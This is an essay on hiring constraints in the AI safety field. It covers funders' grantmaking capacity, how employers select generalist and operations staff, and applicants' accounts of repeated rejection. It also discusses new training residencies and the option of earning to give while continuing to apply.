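Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in May 2026 that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. He was recruiting at the time, but he also described sacrifices Coefficient had made. It had closed an open call for proposals to free staff for finding founders, and it often ended hiring rounds with fewer recruits than planned.

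Even on his account, the recruit's contribution is worth less than $30 million. If a dollar spent next year does 80% as much good as one spent now, moving $30 million a year earlier is worth about $6 million. That is still far more than almost anyone could donate, though it assumes that nobody else would have done the work. Delay can also stop a project altogether. Catherine Brewer, another Coefficient grantmaker, described two researchers who left a major AI company to start an organisation with Coefficient's money. Both had other job offers, and she thinks Coefficient would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly.

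A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that staff time was the real limit, and named five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups were waiting for someone to assess them, but that others wanted to depend less on Coefficient or had further plans that did not meet its funding bar. More grantmakers would not solve those problems. He noted that for groups trying to diversify their funding, money from other donors is scarcer than money from Coefficient, which is a point in favour of earning to give.

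Funders may also be unable to train recruits much faster. Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. Zurek guesses that faster growth might lower the quality of their decisions.

### Policy organisations

There is less evidence about policy support than about the other roles. Zurek found "close to zero" public information about hiring needs at policy and governance organisations, and the fullest account she could find dated from 2023. MATS held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work. Zurek counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance and policy roles. At least a few received plenty of applications but left places unfilled, which she thinks might mean too few applicants met the basic requirements.

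## Whether people turned away from research can get these jobs

In May 2026 the course provider BlueDot Impact held an online panel called *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. Generalists in this field run projects, people or organisations rather than doing research. The panellists described an urgent shortage of them. Some of the audience had just failed to get onto a training programme for generalists and were frustrated that a field so short of people could be so selective. According to *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026), an essay by a student organiser who attended, the panel gave tips on standing out from other applicants but did not explain why competition was so fierce.

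Employers may reject people because most applicants lack the necessary skills, or because employers are bad at recognising those skills. An applicant can gain missing experience, but can do little about poor hiring.

### The same complaint in 2019

Effective altruist organisations had long said that they were talent-constrained when Richard Ngo, in *The career and the community* (2019), called this "a very misleading phrase". The phrase led talented people, especially recent graduates, to look for jobs in the movement that they could not get, and many became disillusioned. 80,000 Hours then explained that the movement lacked people with specific skills, such as the ability to do great AI safety research. Ngo thought this explanation could also mislead people, because they might neglect contacts and credentials.

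Critics blamed 80,000 Hours, which pointed to articles where it had already given the right advice. Ngo thought the responsibility was shared more widely. Young people in the movement admired the staff of its organisations, and each organisation had a reason to invite as many applications as possible. He had himself expected AI safety to be easy to get into. He could not remember reading this anywhere and had mostly picked it up from other students.

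In *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019), a pseudonymous German medical graduate reported getting no offers from 20 applications, despite having ranked 16th among about 6,000 medical students and published eight papers. The applications took about 15 hours each, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work in total. About half were for posts in operations, project management or community-building, so looking beyond research did not lead to an offer either. The graduate suspected that work experience outside research and hospitals might have helped. Earning to give seemed "kind of off the table as well", because the effective altruism movement seemed to have plenty of money for these causes.

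Another applicant replied that they had done better in 2018, when seven applications led to three offers, although one was for a six-week internship and another for a short research camp.

### What applicants lack

For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek gathered what she could find in late April 2026 from roughly the previous three years. She also drew on interviews with five senior operations professionals and conversations with other people in the field. She had been in AI safety for only four months and warned that she might lack context. For generalist jobs she relied partly on anecdotes, which match Kairos and Constellation's account that many people apply but very few are qualified.

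For senior operations posts, employers usually want someone who is both experienced and committed to reducing the risks of AI. According to Zurek, they mostly find committed juniors and experienced people without that commitment. Someone who has tried AI safety research without success often resembles the committed juniors. They know the field but may never have run a budget or managed a team.

How much that knowledge helps depends on the job and the size of the organisation. Zurek, Kairos and Constellation all think outsiders can fill finance and legal posts more easily than posts running programmes or managing talent. Almost every operations job at a small organisation requires some familiarity with AI safety, so an accountant from outside would do better to start with larger organisations. A former trainee researcher has more of an advantage in programme work.

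Some people are hired from outside the AI safety community. Joping Chai, one of the panellists in May, manages people and operations at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. She previously worked at the consultancy BCG X, the online retailer Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division.

Policy work has some requirements that an applicant cannot meet quickly. A government post may require a particular location or citizenship, a security clearance, or a degree in law or policy. Candidates can check these requirements before applying.

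People often gain knowledge and contacts through fellowships, but these mostly select for research skills, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Zurek therefore thinks personal connections are a generalist's most promising way into the field. She entered through a six-month fellowship with a field-building track, and could not imagine becoming a field-builder from outside without something similar.

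### How employers choose

Two experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field reached a similar conclusion in 2026. They contacted about 20 organisations and published their first findings after seven interviews, one of them a follow-up, and one written reply. Most of the people they heard from worked in field-building or governance rather than at technical organisations. The interviewers acknowledged that their own difficulties made them likely to see a problem.

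All but one of the people consulted said or implied that employers mostly hire generalists through personal connections. Open hiring rounds often brought in few applicants, or people who did not know the field well enough. One small research organisation reported no shortage and had filled its latest operations vacancy through a referral. This suggests that a well-connected employer may not notice the problem, even when people outside its network struggle to get in.

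Employers also disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment first, because a new employee can learn about the field later. Others put professional skill first, because anyone who accepts the field's pay and career prospects is probably committed already. The interviewers suspected that some employers mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment. A candidate who fails the first screening at one organisation may therefore do well at another, so one or two rejections are weak evidence about their chances elsewhere.

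Several people told the interviewers that a competent senior professional can learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside contacts take years to develop. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, who learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more effective. If this is typical, employers who require knowledge of the field are screening for something they could easily teach.

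An organiser of a training programme for generalists disagreed, writing that newcomers can take months to learn what they need and often never do. A programme manager at a small organisation may have to make strategic decisions every week, and people who do not understand the field tend to get them wrong. Each view could be right about some jobs. Someone who negotiates with government departments may need only the basics of AI safety, while someone who decides which researchers to train needs to know much more.

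The same two professionals later interviewed 18 experienced people who were trying to enter the field, along with seven organisation leaders and recruiters. Many of the 18 had responded to the first set of findings, so people with complaints were probably over-represented. One candidate had gone through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 could no longer justify spending more time or money on trying.

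One employer received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said that each round routinely produced at least 20 people who seemed qualified to advance, which is hard to reconcile with other employers' reports of five or fewer qualified applicants. But another organisation found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, so some of those 20 may have been less capable than they seemed.

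If 670 people apply for a job, their average chance of getting it is roughly 0.15%. If 20 of them are suitable, each suitable applicant has roughly a 5% chance, and if only five are, each has roughly a 20% chance. In the earlier worked comparison, with the marginal dollar worth half as much as before, a 0.15% chance justifies spending about four hours on an application, and a 5% chance justifies 135 hours. Applicants therefore need some idea of whether they are suitable. Many employers give little or no feedback, so the best clue may be how often an applicant reaches the later stages of hiring.

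### One generalist's attempt to get in

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, became worried about AI safety in late 2025 and began trying to move into the field. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) wrote that two career advice services had told her the field needed her skills, but that she did not often see that need on job boards. As a volunteer, she led a redesign of one AI safety group's events page and rebuilt another's website. She also took a short course, redid her portfolio and went to a conference. After six months of treating her paid work "like a side project", she had some promising leads but no contract.

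Marais's account illustrates how much unpaid work an outsider may do before anyone pays them. It doesn't show how often employers reject generalists, because she was offering freelance services rather than reporting on a series of job applications. A commenter asked whether the field was selecting people who can afford a long period of uncertainty rather than those who could contribute most. Another, with over 20 years in communications and some experience at AI safety organisations, had seen no sign of the reported shortage. A third thought people should at least say that the field needs *highly skilled* generalists, and compared the competition to that in publishing.

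Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, replied that he shared Marais's doubts about the common advice to write publicly. He thought applicants should instead show that they have succeeded at the kind of work they want to do. He also said that if he puts "senior" in a job title, talented young people don't apply, and if he asks for people who have already done the same work, he excludes others who could do it. Referrals from people he trusts solve both problems, but then he doesn't hire anyone outside his circle.

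Other commenters suggested short paid contracts or three-month trials. These would let employers test people with unfamiliar backgrounds, such as the environmental and labour organisers whom Zurek's readers thought the field was overlooking. But trials take up managers' time, and few people with secure jobs would leave them for a three-month contract. Employers rarely find out how well rejected applicants would have done, so it is hard to tell how many good candidates they miss.

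### New programmes and new posts

In June 2026 Kairos and Constellation opened the Generator Residency, a training programme in Berkeley for generalists. It had 15 to 30 places and offered $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel, for about three months. Residents carry out projects with advice from experienced staff. The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within 12 months of the programme's end, so they cannot fully judge the results until August 2027.

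The residency took 27 people. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes their projects but does not report how many found jobs. Two worked as chiefs of staff, one of them at a new organisation, and another worked on recruitment and strategy at METR, which evaluates AI models. Two more organised a free three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Another resident was building a database that lets employers search for promising people from other organisations' programmes and hiring rounds. The database could make personal connections less important, provided that outsiders can get into the programmes.

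Most of the residents' projects involve recruiting, training or matching other people. This work brings in more applicants, who will compete for the same jobs unless employers also create new ones. One reader of the essay about the May panel commented that they had heard people compare AI safety to a pyramid scheme, in which the easiest way to get paid is to persuade others to join. The reader did not think anyone was acting maliciously.

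Some employers are creating jobs. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. It had grown from three employees in January to 12, planned to reach 18 by the end of the year, and was hiring for ten roles. Its generalist jobs had base salaries of $105,000 to $145,000, and more in expensive cities. But interest in the field is growing quickly too. SPAR, Kairos's research training programme, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos said the number of good applications had also risen, though more slowly.

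MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, and Gen Stream runs a London programme for early-career generalists. Gen Stream warns that a cohort may not go ahead if there are too few suitable people.

### Earning, donating and applying again

Someone turned down for direct work can take an ordinary job that builds management or operations experience, donate some of their salary and keep applying. Ngo gave similar advice in 2019, recommending that most effective altruists spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, often outside the movement. He guessed that a new graduate typically takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer. He thought the same person might be more than ten times as valuable in direct work after gaining experience elsewhere, though he was very uncertain about this.

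The hiring evidence from 2026 fits Ngo's advice fairly well, since employers say they particularly lack experienced managers. He also considered the risk that other people would fill the jobs in the meantime, but he expected the number of jobs to keep growing fairly fast, as it has at Kairos.

The highest-paid job may not be the best for this plan. A software engineer who manages nobody might donate more than an operations manager at a growing company, but the manager is gaining experience that AI safety employers want. In the first set of employer interviews, the person with the most direct experience of hiring said the best sign of a good operations candidate was previous work at a nonprofit. Nonprofit jobs often pay less, so someone who takes one may have to donate less in return for a better chance of direct work later.

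A full-time job also leaves less time for learning about AI safety and meeting people in the field. A software engineer who replied to Marais struggled to contribute much to a volunteer project on AI and animals alongside his job. Someone who wants to do programme work could take a part-time course or help with one small project, since employers for those jobs expect knowledge of the field. Saving some money before donating heavily also makes sense, because a later move may involve a pay cut or months without work.

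Spending several years elsewhere is a greater loss if the next few years are especially important for AI safety. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising early-career participants would need one to three years to start having an impact, but now thinks they need only about five to nine months. The shorter estimate is a reason to keep applying from the start rather than wait to gain enough experience in an ordinary job. But it covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, and someone several employers have turned down may need longer.
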